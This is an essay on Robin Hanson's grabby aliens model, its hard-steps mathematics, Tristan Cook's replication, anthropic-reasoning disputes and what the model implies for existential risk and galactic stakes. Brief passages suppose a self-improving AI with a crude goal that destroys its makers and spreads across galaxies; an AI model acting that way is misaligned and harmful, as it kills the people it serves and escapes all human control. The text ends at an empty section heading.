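# The grabby aliens model and the stakes of AI existential risk

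## Estimating when and where expanding alien civilizations appear

The grabby aliens model is a statistical model of how civilizations that spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light come to fill the universe. It is relevant to the debate about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. One common reason for giving such risks great weight is that humanity's descendants might settle a vast number of galaxies. This argument usually assumes that those galaxies would otherwise stay empty. If other civilizations will fill them anyway, it is less clear how much would be lost if humanity failed to settle them.

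Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, developed the model with Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson. Their 2021 paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, divides civilizations into two kinds. A grabby (or "loud") civilization expands fast, visibly changes the space it controls, lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it, and prevents new civilizations from arising there. A quiet civilization does not expand, does not last, or does not visibly change its surroundings. Humanity is quiet so far. Hanson later concluded that the future value of the universe does not all depend on humanity, but that conclusion is only as reliable as the model's estimate of when and where grabby civilizations appear.

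Many of the methods come from S. Jay Olson, a physicist at Boise State University. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, described the spread of life with the mathematics of a phase transition, such as bubbles forming in a liquid. Bubbles start at random points and grow at a steady speed, so even if starting points are very rare, the untouched fraction of space shrinks toward zero over time. A "civilization" in these models need not be anything its makers wanted. Olson listed an AI accident as one possible cause of expansion, in which a self-improving system with a crude goal has no reason to stop at the edge of its home galaxy.

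A year later, Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, used humanity's arrival date as evidence of how common expanding civilizations are. Once expanders have reached every galaxy, no new civilization can evolve in an untouched one. If humanity is a fairly typical arrival, this limits how common expanders can be. Olson worked through 81 scenarios, each with an assumption about how the birth rate of civilizations varies over cosmic time. He based these assumptions on the history of star and planet formation. Hanson's team replaced them with a simpler rule from a theory of how intelligent life evolves.

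### The hard-steps rule

Brandon Carter introduced that theory in 1983. A planet has to pass through a sequence of stages to get from dead matter to a technological civilization. These may include the origin of life, multicellular life and language. A hard step is a stage whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable, so most planets never get through even one.

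Suppose a step takes *a* years on average and is equally likely to happen in any year. If the planet stays habitable for a much shorter time *T*, the chance that the step happens at all is close to *T*/*a*. Now require *n* such steps in order. The chance that they fall at any particular set of moments is the same whichever moments one picks, so the total chance depends on how many ways there are to fit *n* ordered moments into the available time. That quantity is *T*ⁿ/*n*!, which gives

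P(T) ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

The difficulty of the individual steps affects only the constant in the denominator, and the exponent is the number of steps. With six steps, doubling the habitable time multiplies the chance by 64, and a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance, as long as the steps remain hard over the longer span.

The same reasoning gives a second result, which the estimate of *n* depends on. On the rare planets that succeed, the *n* steps divide the habitable time into *n* + 1 gaps, including the one left over at the end. Every gap has the same average length, *T*/(*n* + 1), however much harder one step is than another. The Foresight Institute's *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens* summarizes a talk in which Hanson compares this to picking a row of locks before a deadline. Someone who gets lucky and opens them all in time will have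 spent about as long on the very hard locks as on the less hard ones.

Cancer researchers have used the same mathematical model since 1953. In it, a cell becomes cancerous only after several mutations, each of which would normally take far longer than a lifetime. Human cancers typically need six or seven. Researchers have confirmed the power law in the timing of cancer. Whether evolution on planets works this way is a separate, disputed question.

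### Why humans look early

In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that humans appeared fairly near the end of the Sun's life, as the hard-steps rule predicts, but bizarrely early compared with the lifespans of stars in general. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times longer.

If planets around those long-lived stars can host advanced life, the power law implies that nearly all of it should appear there, trillions of years from now. Hanson and colleagues summed the chances over star formation dates and planet lifetimes. They report that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless *n* is under 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Their detailed results are less extreme. With six hard steps and planet lifetimes capped at 10 billion years, today's date can fall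 as late as about the tenth percentile, which is early but not extraordinary, so the puzzle depends largely on the long-lived planets.

The puzzle could therefore be resolved if small, long-lived stars are bad places for life. Their planets tend to keep one face toward the star, and they suffer more from flares and early loss of atmosphere. Hanson's team found that weighting the odds heavily toward larger stars was not enough; small stars have to be excluded almost entirely. They add that many of these drawbacks hardly matter on ocean worlds, which make up a large share of planets, so excluding small stars means assuming that intelligence can arise only by a route like Earth's.

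Their own explanation is that advanced life has a deadline. If grabby civilizations fill the universe within the next few billion years and stop newcomers from arising, then advanced life can't emerge during the trillions of years when most of it would otherwise have appeared. Everyone who sees an apparently empty universe must have arrived before the deadline, and among them an arrival date of 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang is unremarkable. The argument depends on this step from earliness to aliens more than on any other, and philosophers have attacked it.

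### Three parameters and the facts that fix them

The model has three adjustable numbers: the power *n*, the rate at which grabby civilizations appear, and the speed at which they expand.

Earth's history provides an estimate of the exponent. Life seems to have started about 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. The whole habitable window is about 5.4 billion years. If *e* hard steps have happened here, each gap should average 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years. Setting that equal to 1.1 gives 3.9 steps, and setting it equal to 0.4 gives 12.5. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on two gaps on one planet. Uncertainty about when life began could alone put the higher figure anywhere from 5.7 to 26. Long delays and easy steps would lower the count, since they use up part of the window. Hard steps before Earth formed, or still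 ahead of us, would raise it. The exponent for a whole galaxy also tends to be larger than the exponent for a single planet. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a cautious middle value and treat 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

Hanson's team estimates the birth rate of grabby civilizations from today's date. They treat the present as a random draw from the dates at which these civilizations begin, with every place in the order of births equally likely. If grabby civilizations were far more common than in the model, they would have filled the universe long ago, and humanity would be improbably late. If they were far rarer, most would begin far in the future, and humanity would be improbably early. For powers of 3 or more, this method determines the rate to within about a factor of two.

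The model uses humanity as a sample of grabby civilizations, though humanity has not become one. The authors argue by analogy that a visitor to a strange planet who can tell that she could jump 1.3 metres there, against half a metre on Earth, does not need to jump to infer that the planet's gravity is about that of Mars. The method does require that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that its place and time are not unusual among those where grabby civilizations start.

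The estimate of how fast alien civilizations expand comes from the fact that we see none. In the model, a region under alien control would typically look much bigger than the full Moon, so astronomers would have noticed it. The model also implies that such civilizations should already control a large part of the universe. We could still see none of them if they expand fast, because their light would reach us only shortly before they did. Ignoring the expansion of space, the first light from a civilization that starts a billion light-years away would reach Earth after a billion years. If it expanded at half the speed of light, its frontier would arrive a billion years after that, and anyone on Earth could see it coming in the meantime. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, they would have only about 110 million years to see it. Most places from which such a civilization is visible have already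 been overrun by it, so no observers like us are there.

Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, turned this selection effect into a short formula. If expanders move at a fraction *v* of the speed of light and have already filled a share *h* of the universe, the chance that an observer in untouched space sees at least one of them is

1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1)

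With 45% of the universe full, that comes to about 98% at half the speed of light, 56% at three-quarters and 20% at nine-tenths. An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against slow expansion but only weak evidence against fast expansion. Hanson's team finds speeds below a third of light speed very unlikely, and its press release, Grabby Aliens (2021), puts the speed at over half light speed.

These estimates all assume that alien territory looks different from the rest of space. If the changes are too subtle for astronomers to have noticed, their observations no longer constrain the expansion speed, but the other two estimates still hold as long as people would notice being inside such a territory. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), for example, still uses this weaker form of the model, keeping its limits on how densely expanding civilizations can be spaced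 but allowing their expansion to be hard to see.

### When the frontiers meet

Given the three numbers, the simulation program scatters 100 million candidate births at random positions in a box, with dates that follow the power law. It goes through them from earliest to latest and removes any whose position an earlier civilization has already reached. The remaining candidates are the grabby civilizations, and each expands until it meets its neighbours. To account for the expansion of the universe, the program uses coordinates that move with the galaxies and a stretched "model time" in which a frontier advances at a constant rate. It then uses today's date to convert model time back into years.

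On these runs grabby civilizations now control 40 to 50% of the volume of the universe. Each will end up with somewhere between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants, if they expand, would meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Hanson and colleagues also give exact figures for two combinations of power and speed:

| Scenario | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
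| Power 6, half the speed of light | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.226 billion years |
| Power 12, three-quarters of the speed of light | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

*Time until a grabby civilization meets its first neighbour.*

The headline range runs roughly from the lower quartile of the fast scenario to the upper quartile of the slow one, so it leaves out much of what the model allows at both ends. Nearly all the difference between the rows comes from the power. A higher power bunches the births closer together in time, so neighbours have less of a head start on one another. Speed hardly affects the wait, because halving it also halves the typical distance between civilizations. The estimate is therefore little affected by the slow scenario's speed, which fits poorly with what we see in the sky. At half the speed of light, at least three-quarters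 of grabby civilizations can already see another one when they begin.

These are the times until two expanding frontiers meet, which differ from the times until aliens would reach Earth if nobody from Earth ever left. Estimating what would be lost if humanity failed requires both.

If today is 1 in model time, clock time grows as the cube of model time under the conversion Hanson's team uses for most of its results. An alien frontier due to reach Earth at 1.05 would therefore arrive when the universe is about 1.158 times its current age, or about 16 billion years old, which is 2.2 billion years from now. If humanity starts expanding today at the same speed as the aliens, the two frontiers meet halfway, at 1.025, which is 1.1 billion years from now. An estimate that we could meet aliens in roughly a billion years therefore implies that they would take roughly two billion years to reach an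 Earth that never expanded.

### Quiet civilizations and humanity's own odds

The three fitted numbers don't determine how many civilizations stay quiet. Hanson's team treats the ratio of quiet civilizations to grabby ones as an unknown, *R*, so each quiet civilization has a one-in-*R* chance of becoming grabby. They can, however, calculate how large *R* would have to be for us to expect quiet neighbours.

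If the power is 6 and a quiet civilization lasts a million years, *R* must exceed 1,000 before we should expect even one to have been active anywhere along the path of light now reaching Earth. It must exceed 10,000 before we should expect our galaxy to have ever held another quiet civilization, and 10 million before we should expect one to be active in the galaxy today. That last threshold rises tenfold if quiet civilizations last only 100,000 years.

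This is discouraging for anyone listening for signals, and a discovery would be worse news for humanity's prospects. Humanity is one of the quiet civilizations, so its chance of ever expanding is about one in *R*. Clear traces of a single extinct civilization elsewhere in the Milky Way would suggest that *R* is in the tens of thousands, and that only about one in ten thousand civilizations at our stage goes on to expand. Some of the others may prefer to stay at home, but Hanson and colleagues note that many of the ways a civilization can fail to become grabby involve being unable to expand, such as dying out or becoming permanently and severely limited. When one of them ran a Twitter poll about humanity's prospects, the median answer implied a 40% chance of expanding, or an *R* of about 2.5. If *R* is that low, the galaxy probably had no civilizations before ours.

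The self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence, also supports a high *R*, and it does so without any new discovery. The rule favours worlds that contain more observers like us. Such observers live in quiet civilizations, so the rule raises the odds of each value of *R* in proportion to its size. Someone who accepts it has to start out more pessimistic about humanity's chances than biology and astronomy alone would suggest. This pessimism covers only failures that leave a civilization quiet, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread across the galaxies would count as grabby.

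## Checking how far the estimate can be trusted

When Hanson's team treats humanity's date as a random draw, it takes a side in a long dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, we should reason as though we were drawn at random from all possible observers, so a world is more probable the more observers like us it contains. Under the self-sampling assumption, the draw is only from observers who actually exist, within a chosen group called the reference class, so what matters is the share of that group in our situation.

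The two rules can favour different hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis implies 1,000 civilizations, 10 of them like ours, and another implies 10 civilizations, one of them like ours. Self-indication favours the first hypothesis by ten to one, while self-sampling favours the second by the same ratio because 10% of its civilizations are like ours, compared with 1% under the first.

### Cook's replication

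In 2022 the researcher Tristan Cook rebuilt the model to see how much depends on this choice. His version has eight uncertain quantities, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, the expansion speed, and the fraction of civilizations that become grabby. He used three sets of starting probabilities (priors). The "bullish" set makes few hard steps likely, and therefore many civilizations; the "bearish" set makes more steps likely; and the "balanced" set gives a median of about one civilization per observable universe. He then updated on the facts that we exist now, about 4.5 billion years into a habitable window of about 5.5 billion, and that we see no grabby civilizations.

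| Prior | Self-indication | Self-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Bullish | under 0.1% | 68% |
| Balanced | under 0.1% | 89% |
| Bearish | under 0.1% | 95% |

*Cook's credence, after updating, that humanity is alone in the observable universe.*

For the self-sampling column, the reference class is everyone in a civilization that has not become grabby. Cook says that Hanson's paper uses this class implicitly. With it, Cook is about 85% confident that no grabby civilizations lie in our future light cone, the region that a signal leaving Earth today could still reach. He therefore failed to reproduce the paper's main finding using what he takes to be its own rule.

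Even so, among the worlds Cook sampled, the one that best fit the facts under either rule had about 7,000 grabby civilizations per observable universe, already controlling about 22% of it. Self-sampling still favors emptier worlds because they have much more of the prior probability.

Cook prefers to ask how one should bet, given that every exact copy of the decision maker in a very large universe will make the same bet. On this approach, a total utilitarian, who cares about the sum of welfare, should act as if grabby civilizations almost certainly exist, while an average utilitarian should act as if they probably don't. Either answer can reverse if civilizations that meet are likely to fight destructive wars or to gain a lot from trade.

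### The argument over Earth's remaining time

Cook also thinks the paper contains an error. Hanson's team estimates the number of hard steps partly from the 1.1 billion years that complex life has left on Earth. According to Cook, this implicitly compares Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, while the claim that humans are early compares us with civilizations on all planets, including those that stay habitable for trillions of years.

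Under the narrow comparison, several hard steps are plausible but humans aren't especially early, since nearly all life on such planets will appear within about 50 billion years. Under the broad comparison, the shortness of Earth's window is strong evidence against a large number of steps. Cook illustrates this with equal numbers of planets lasting 5 billion and 100 billion years. By the power law, a long-lived planet is 20 times as likely as a short-lived one to produce a civilization if there is one hard step, 400 times if there are two and 8,000 times if there are three. Someone who lives on a short-lived planet should therefore conclude that there is probably only one hard step.

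Hanson replied in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that his team had already said that one has to assume few hard steps or short-lived planets unless there is a deadline. He also objected to Cook's priors, which have medians of 0, 1 and 3 for the number of steps and about 10 billion years for the longest habitable lifetime. Hanson puts the actual median planet lifetime at 5,000 billion years. An analysis that nearly excludes many steps and long lifetimes can't show that the two are incompatible.

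Cook conceded that his prior on the number of steps had been naive, but he stood by the charge of switching comparisons. He added that a deadline removes only part of the long-lived planets' advantage. Suppose planets become habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and the deadline comes at 20 billion. A long-lived planet has 15 billion years, about three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, that makes it 3⁶, or 729, times as likely to produce a civilization. An earlier deadline shrinks this factor, but it would still be roughly 64 if the deadline were a billion years from now.

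Hanson is right that Cook's percentages depend heavily on his priors. But Cook's complaint about consistency still seems partly correct. Hanson's team estimates the power using our late arrival within Earth's window, which is evidence for many steps, but not the shortness of that window, which is evidence against them.

### Why we are not grabby ourselves

If grabby civilizations fill the universe, nearly all observers who ever live may belong to them. In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, Barta (2023) asks why we aren't among them. Hanson counts it against a hypothesis if it makes observers around long-lived stars, such as red dwarfs, vastly more common than observers like us. By the same standard, it should count against the grabby hypothesis that it makes grabby observers vastly more common. Excluding grabby observers from the reference class because we know we aren't grabby would also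 justify excluding red dwarf observers, since we know we don't orbit a red dwarf. That would remove the puzzle the model is supposed to solve.

One possible answer is that grabby territory contains few or no observers, perhaps because automated probes or unconscious AI systems run it. Barta finds this unappealing, though the model doesn't rule it out. Hanson told readers who raised the same problem that humans are bound to be unusual in some ways under any theory. When Cook included grabby observers in the reference class, his credence in being alone hardly changed, at 64%, 85% and 92%.

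Philosophers object more generally that our early date is surprising only if we imagine knowing the whole history of stars and planets without knowing our own place in it. Nobody has ever been in that position, so it is hard to say how probable a universe full of grabby civilizations should have seemed beforehand. The doomsday argument, which infers from our early place among all humans that humanity will end soon, has the same structure and weakness.

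A simpler calculation doesn't compare us with aliens. Let *T* be the date at which aliens reach Earth and *t* today's date. If we have no idea of the timescale, the prior for *T* is proportional to 1/*T*. If humanity had to appear before *T*, the power law makes the chance of appearing at *t* proportional to *t*ⁿ/*T*ⁿ⁺¹. Multiplying the two gives a distribution proportional to 1/*T*ⁿ⁺², with an average of *t* + *t*/*n*. For six steps, the expected wait is 2.3 billion years, close to the model's estimate for an Earth that never expands. But this calculation assumes that aliens will come, and it relies on a form of self-sampling. Under self-indication, the chance of appearing today is the same for every *T* later than today, so our date is no evidence of how long the wait will be.

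### Planets of red dwarf stars

The earliness puzzle depends on red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that live longest. If their planets can't support advanced life, the puzzle largely disappears, and self-sampling favours an emptier universe. When Cook switched to a prior with a median habitable lifetime of 500 billion years, his credence under self-sampling that we are alone fell from 89% to about 58%. He concludes that anyone certain these planets can support advanced life should expect grabby civilizations in our future light cone, even under self-sampling.

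*Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) makes the related point that if there are hard steps, we are unlikely to orbit a yellow star unless planets that always keep the same face toward their star are uninhabitable. David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, thinks that red dwarfs don't allow creatures like us to develop. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a 2024 reply to one of Kipping's videos, Hanson agrees that our star's large size is modestly surprising, but he again points to ocean worlds around small stars.

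Hanson has suggested a middle position, in which a planet's chance of completing the steps depends on both how long it lasts and how much living activity it supports. A planet that lasts 100 times as long but supports a hundredth of the activity would then have no advantage. Finding out whether red dwarf planets can support advanced life would therefore change the self-sampling estimate a lot but the self-indication estimate very little.

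### Whether there were any hard steps

Carter inferred hard steps from the fact that humans took about half the Sun's lifetime to appear. He argued that if intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth, and he could think of no good reason for a long delay.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that each stage may have been likely once the environment allowed it, with slow changes to the planet determining when each one happened. Earth had almost no oxygen in its atmosphere for about the first half of its history, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. Complex cells and animals needed oxygen, and humans need at least 53 to 59% of the present level to live somewhere permanently. Earth has therefore been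 reliably suitable for humans for only the last 9% of its history.

One argument for hard steps is that several candidate steps, such as the origin of complex cells, seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that the first success may have prevented others by taking over the available niche, or that other successes may have died out without leaving a trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures around 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Biologists know of only three such species. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know they had existed.

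Mills and colleagues do not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model. They acknowledge that the five most popular candidate hard steps are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, as the model predicts. If the rise of oxygen was itself improbable, it would count as a geological hard step.

Kipping made a similar argument in his video, and Hanson's reply applies here too. If intelligence is nearly inevitable on Earth-like planets, and such planets aren't extremely rare, there should be an enormous number of civilizations at our stage among the roughly 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe. Almost none of them can have gone on to expand visibly, which Hanson considers very bad news about our future.

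The model's dates depend on the power *n*, so they fail if there were no hard steps. The idea that a few expanders can fill the universe does not. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, assumes only that each galaxy has a constant small chance λ per year of producing something that spreads at speed *u* and leaves no room for observers like us. Something that started *s* years ago has reached us if it began within a distance of *us*. If we ignore the expansion of space, the expected number of such arrivals over a period *T* is

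X = (π/3) × g × λ × u³ × T⁴

where *g* is the number of galaxies per unit of volume. The filled share of the universe is then 1 − e^(−X), apart from a small correction for galaxies that produce their own expander.

Kipping's full calculation includes the expansion of space and lets expanders start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, one origin per million galaxies is enough to half-fill the universe by now, or one per billion if they spread at near light speed. Ten times as many origins would leave only 0.1% of the universe empty.

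If our existence is the only evidence, self-sampling hardly favours any filled share over another, since even a nearly full universe has some empty pockets, where all observers like us would live. Under self-indication, Kipping weights each rate λ by λe^(−kλ), where *k* is a constant. This weight is the rate at which observers arise multiplied by the share of space still empty, and it peaks when the universe is 63% full. That is fairly close to the 40 to 50% in Hanson's model, even though Kipping's model has no hard steps, but the result assumes that observers arise in proportion to expanders. Kipping calls the weighting heuristic and warns against extending his model into the far future, because it leaves out the ageing of stars.

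### Whether anyone expands so fast

In his video, Kipping also objected that near-light speeds make the hypothesis impossible to falsify, since we wouldn't see the aliens coming. Hanson replied that seeing them would reveal their speed, and that we will learn much sooner how fast we can travel ourselves. In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), Kipping and Geraint Lewis accept that searches of other galaxies could in principle verify the hypothesis.

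The astronomer Avi Loeb objected that such speeds would need unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson answered that promising designs already exist for 15% of the speed of light, and that his team inferred the high speed from data. But that inference works only if visible civilizations already fill much of the universe. If the practical limit is a tenth of the speed of light, the chance of seeing none of them in a universe 45% full is about 1 in 10²⁵⁹ by Olson's formula. We would then have to conclude that civilizations are much rarer than the model implies, or hard to see.

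Astronomers have looked for the most visible kind of expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* cites a survey called G-HAT, which searched infrared data for galaxies where a civilization had turned much of the starlight into waste heat. The survey found no clear cases, but it could have missed less conspicuous expansion.

Philosophical critics add that the scenario requires the power law and every defining feature of a grabby civilization, and that each extra condition makes the scenario less likely. A civilization that wants to keep expanding after it meets others might also do better by sharing space and staying inconspicuous. The usual reply is that a few persistent expanders are enough, even if most civilizations stop. This reply works if expansion is merely difficult, but not if something stops every civilization, such as intergalactic travel being impossible.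 The critics conclude that any confidence about the future of life in the universe is misplaced.

### What self-indication implies about humanity's prospects

Self-indication makes grabby civilizations nearly certain in Cook's runs, but it also lowers humanity's chance of becoming one. Katja Grace made an early version of this argument in *SIA doomsday* (2010), using the Great Filter, Hanson's name for whatever stops most dead matter from giving rise to an expanding civilization. More planets reach our stage if the filter comes after it, so self-indication favours a filter that is still ahead of us.

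*SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the filter depend on time, and that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, include the date and still get a similar result. Let γ be the rate at which civilizations at our stage appear, *q* the chance that one expands, and *v* its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The number of civilizations that appear today in empty space is proportional to

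γ × e^(−γqv³s)

where *s* depends on the history of the universe up to now. Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude of γ as equally likely over a very wide range. Averaging over them gives a weight of 1/(*qv*³), and *s* drops out. One should therefore divide the prior probability of each *q* by *q*, which amounts to the earlier adjustment to *R*, and that of each *v* by *v*³, and then rescale.

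The correction can be large. Someone evenly split between a 50% and a 1% chance of expansion should end up about 98% confident in the 1% figure. Someone evenly split between top speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 times the speed of light should end up 99.9% confident in the lower speed. If *q* is the product of several independent chances, such as surviving and then choosing to expand, the same correction applies to each.

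A thorough search that found no expanding civilizations would cancel the correction to speed but not the correction to *q*. Only our starting to expand would reverse the correction to *q*. Olson and Ord think spacecraft development could test self-indication, which predicts that practical speeds will turn out surprisingly low. If fast travel came to look increasingly feasible, that would also discredit the pessimism about survival.

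*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* offers a different objection. A civilization that controlled many galaxies could simulate enormous numbers of people in our position. Self-indication therefore favours worlds where some civilization succeeded and we are among its simulations. Cook likewise found that self-indication no longer implied low odds of expansion once he included simulations. This is not very reassuring, because people in a short-lived simulation won't settle any galaxies. If we assume we aren't simulated, the original argument applies again.

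### Which results survive

The estimate of when we could meet aliens is the most vulnerable because it depends on both the hard-steps assumption and treating today's date as a random draw. The estimate of how fast aliens expand depends on their territory being visible, and the self-indication assumption favours lower speeds unless astronomers can be confident that they would have seen that territory.

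The claim that grabby civilizations exist within reach holds up well under the self-indication assumption, even if red dwarf planets are barren. Under the self-sampling assumption, it depends on those planets and on the choice of priors. The limit on how common expanding civilizations can be is more robust because it doesn't assume hard steps or visible expansion. It does assume that expanding civilizations leave no room for observers like us, and under self-sampling it also depends on the current age of the universe. It is only an upper limit, so it is consistent with a universe in which nobody else ever expands and the galaxies humanity failed to settle would stay empty.

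## What Hanson says remains at stake

In *What Is At Stake?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson works out what the model means for human choices. He contrasts two views of history. In the traditional Christian view, God decides the overall course of events, and individuals can choose good or evil but affect only the people around them. In the view he attributes to today's elites, all future value in the universe depends on what we do now. On this view, bad choices about global warming or AI might kill everyone and prevent all future civilization, or leave descendants who survive but never achieve most of what was possible.

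Hanson rejects the elite view because of the deadline that he thinks explains why we arrived so early. If grabby aliens will control all of space within about a billion years, the universe will be full of civilizations whatever happens on Earth. We would still affect two things, which are what our descendants experience before they meet aliens and the mix of cultures once many civilizations have met and begun to change one another. He estimates that the period before our descendants meet aliens will last a billion years, give or take a factor of ten.

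Hanson still calls the value that depends on us "astronomical", and objects only to the claim that everything is at stake. A billion years is over 3,000 times as long as our species has existed, and we could have an enormous number of descendants in that time.

Hanson assumes that after contact the universe will contain plenty of creatures who find their lives worth living. He treats as open how much human attitudes will influence the hundreds or more alien civilizations we might eventually deal with. If our descendants reach that point and can't get others to copy anything of theirs, whether by appeal, persuasion or force, he thinks their survival no longer makes much difference. He therefore asks us to try about as hard to become worth emulating as we do to avoid extinction.

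People alive today probably can't do much about this. In another post, *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, Hanson expects innovations such as reason, laughter, love, law and markets to last because they are so useful, while other attitudes and values drift without obvious limits. But the traits useful enough to last a billion years are probably also the ones aliens are most likely to have developed, so the distinctively human traits are the most likely to have disappeared before aliens meet us.

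Hanson also says we have "strong evidence" that not all future value is in our hands. That is too strong, given the disputes over self-sampling and red dwarfs. He is more careful in *Beware Cosmic Errors*, where he warns that long-distance travel or our own future evolution may be much harder than they seem, or that unknown disasters may regularly wipe out life across the cosmos. If nobody can travel between galaxies, distant galaxies are not at stake. If civilizations are much rarer than the model implies, the view he rejects, that all future value is in our hands, is close to correct.

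### Who holds the galaxies after contact

Hanson's list leaves out the lives that our descendants would lead after they meet aliens. Yet *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* counts galaxies on the assumption that each civilization stops where it meets its neighbours and keeps what it has. Those later lives could make up nearly all of the total. Hanson estimates that dark energy will permanently separate galaxy clusters in roughly a hundred billion years. Suppose our descendants' territory grows as a sphere at a steady speed for a billion years until contact, then stays the same size for the other 99 billion. Its average volume during growth is a quarter of its final volume. If value is proportional to volume multiplied by time, only about 0.25% of it comes before contact. Even if contact took 10 billion years, the share would be under 3%.

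Hanson could reply that aliens would have filled those galaxies anyway, so we should count only the difference we make. That is reasonable, but it changes both of his stakes. The first should then cover the time until aliens would have arrived without us, which at Earth is about twice as long as the wait for first contact. The second should include how much better or worse our descendants would use those galaxies than aliens would have, as well as our descendants' influence on other cultures. Someone who thinks alien lives are just as good as those of our descendants can accept something close to Hanson's limit, but it leaves out most of what is at stake for someone who expects most aliens to waste their galaxies.

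All this matters only if civilizations can hold on to their territory. Rob Wiblin, in *War in space*, a video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarizes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each under the control of a fully developed civilization. It considers three kinds of weapon:

- Lasers give no warning. If a whole galaxy's lasers fired together, they could deliver 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But over the 2.5 million light-years between Andromeda and the Milky Way, the attacker would be aiming at where things were 5 million years before the beam arrives. Stars move predictably enough to hit, whereas habitats that change course at random do not.
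- Projectiles at nine-tenths of the speed of light can steer toward a moving target. Defenders who see the launch have about 250,000 years to prepare, and they only need to push each projectile slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it.
- Invasion ships have to slow down on arrival. Their exhaust would give them away for thousands of years, and they would then face an enemy with all its industry nearby.

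Wiblin concludes that "whoever grabs a galaxy first likely keeps it". Whether it is good for our descendants to have the galaxy then depends on whether they are better than the civilization that would otherwise have taken it.

Hanson is less sure that borders would hold. In *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022), he points out that a civilization can expand at half the speed of light by sending tiny seeds that grow using whatever they find on arrival. Armies can't grow from seeds, and moving them faster than about 2% of the speed of light may take a ruinous amount of resources. Even at 2%, ignoring the expansion of space, a front would advance 2 billion light-years in a hundred billion years, which is twice the width of a civilization that had expanded at half the speed of light for a billion years.

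Conquest on this scale would require several conditions to hold at once. Military resources would have to be easy to move, and defenders could have at most a small advantage. The attacker's government would have to be strong enough to tax its interior to support a distant border, while the losing side would have to be unable to stop its own people from fleeing or surrendering. Millidge's analysis is strong evidence against a small defensive advantage, at least between galaxies.

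Hanson fears damage even without a successful conquest. Civilizations would have to decide how much to put into defence long before they knew anything about their neighbours. If they feared the worst, they might send much or even most of their resources to the border, where they would meet another well-armed civilization and never use them. This would greatly reduce the value of keeping their territory. Wiblin expects much less waste, because sensors and mobile habitats would use only a small share of a galaxy's resources.

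Territory might also stop mattering without any war. Hanson notes that the parts of a civilization may cooperate no better with one another than with strangers. In that case, each local conflict would depend on who had more resources nearby, and the border between two civilizations would mean little. Our descendants would be scattered through a mixed population, and only their cultural influence would still matter. Hanson's billion-year limit fits best in this situation. But he also expects pressure against being distinctive. Where three civilizations meet, two can gang up on the third, so each has a reason to seem as similar to the others as it can.

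### If humanity stays at home

Humanity could give up most of Hanson's first stake without any catastrophe. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he expects that within a few centuries a strong world government may be managing economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies would threaten these policies because they could let their populations explode, adopt different values or outcompete industries at home, and distance would make them almost impossible to supervise. A single colony that escaped control and kept expanding could undo all the government's other successes, so the government might ban interstellar colonies. A ban would leave our descendants at a great disadvantage when grabby aliens arrived, but Hanson doubts that a danger a billion years away would count for much against more immediate worries.

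This is speculation about politics, and the model provides no probability for it. But it shows that trying to protect the future from one kind of loss could cause another. A lasting ban would itself count as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone on Earth was content.

A humanity that never expanded might still have some influence. In *Non-Grabby Legacies* (2021), Hanson argues that the aliens who eventually reach Earth will probably not have met another grabby civilization yet. They will want to know how such a civilization might behave, and the few quiet civilizations they have found will be among their best evidence. If humans were still here, the aliens might devote a lot of resources to preserving and studying them. If humans were gone, the aliens would look for remains, which would last much longer on the Moon or Mars than on Earth.

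People could prepare for this by leaving stores of data and sending out signals now that would later prove how old those stores were. Hanson imagines people mixing the information aliens want with the information that specifies their own minds, so that the easiest way for aliens to get what they want is to revive those minds. In a later note he adds that quiet civilizations might help grabby ones avoid conflict. Two grabby civilizations about to meet could both have received messages from dozens of the same quiet civilizations, which would give them shared expectations about how to behave. That would be real influence on the later mix of cultures, but Hanson thinks most of the effect we can expect to have comes from the scenarios where we expand.

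### AIs as descendants

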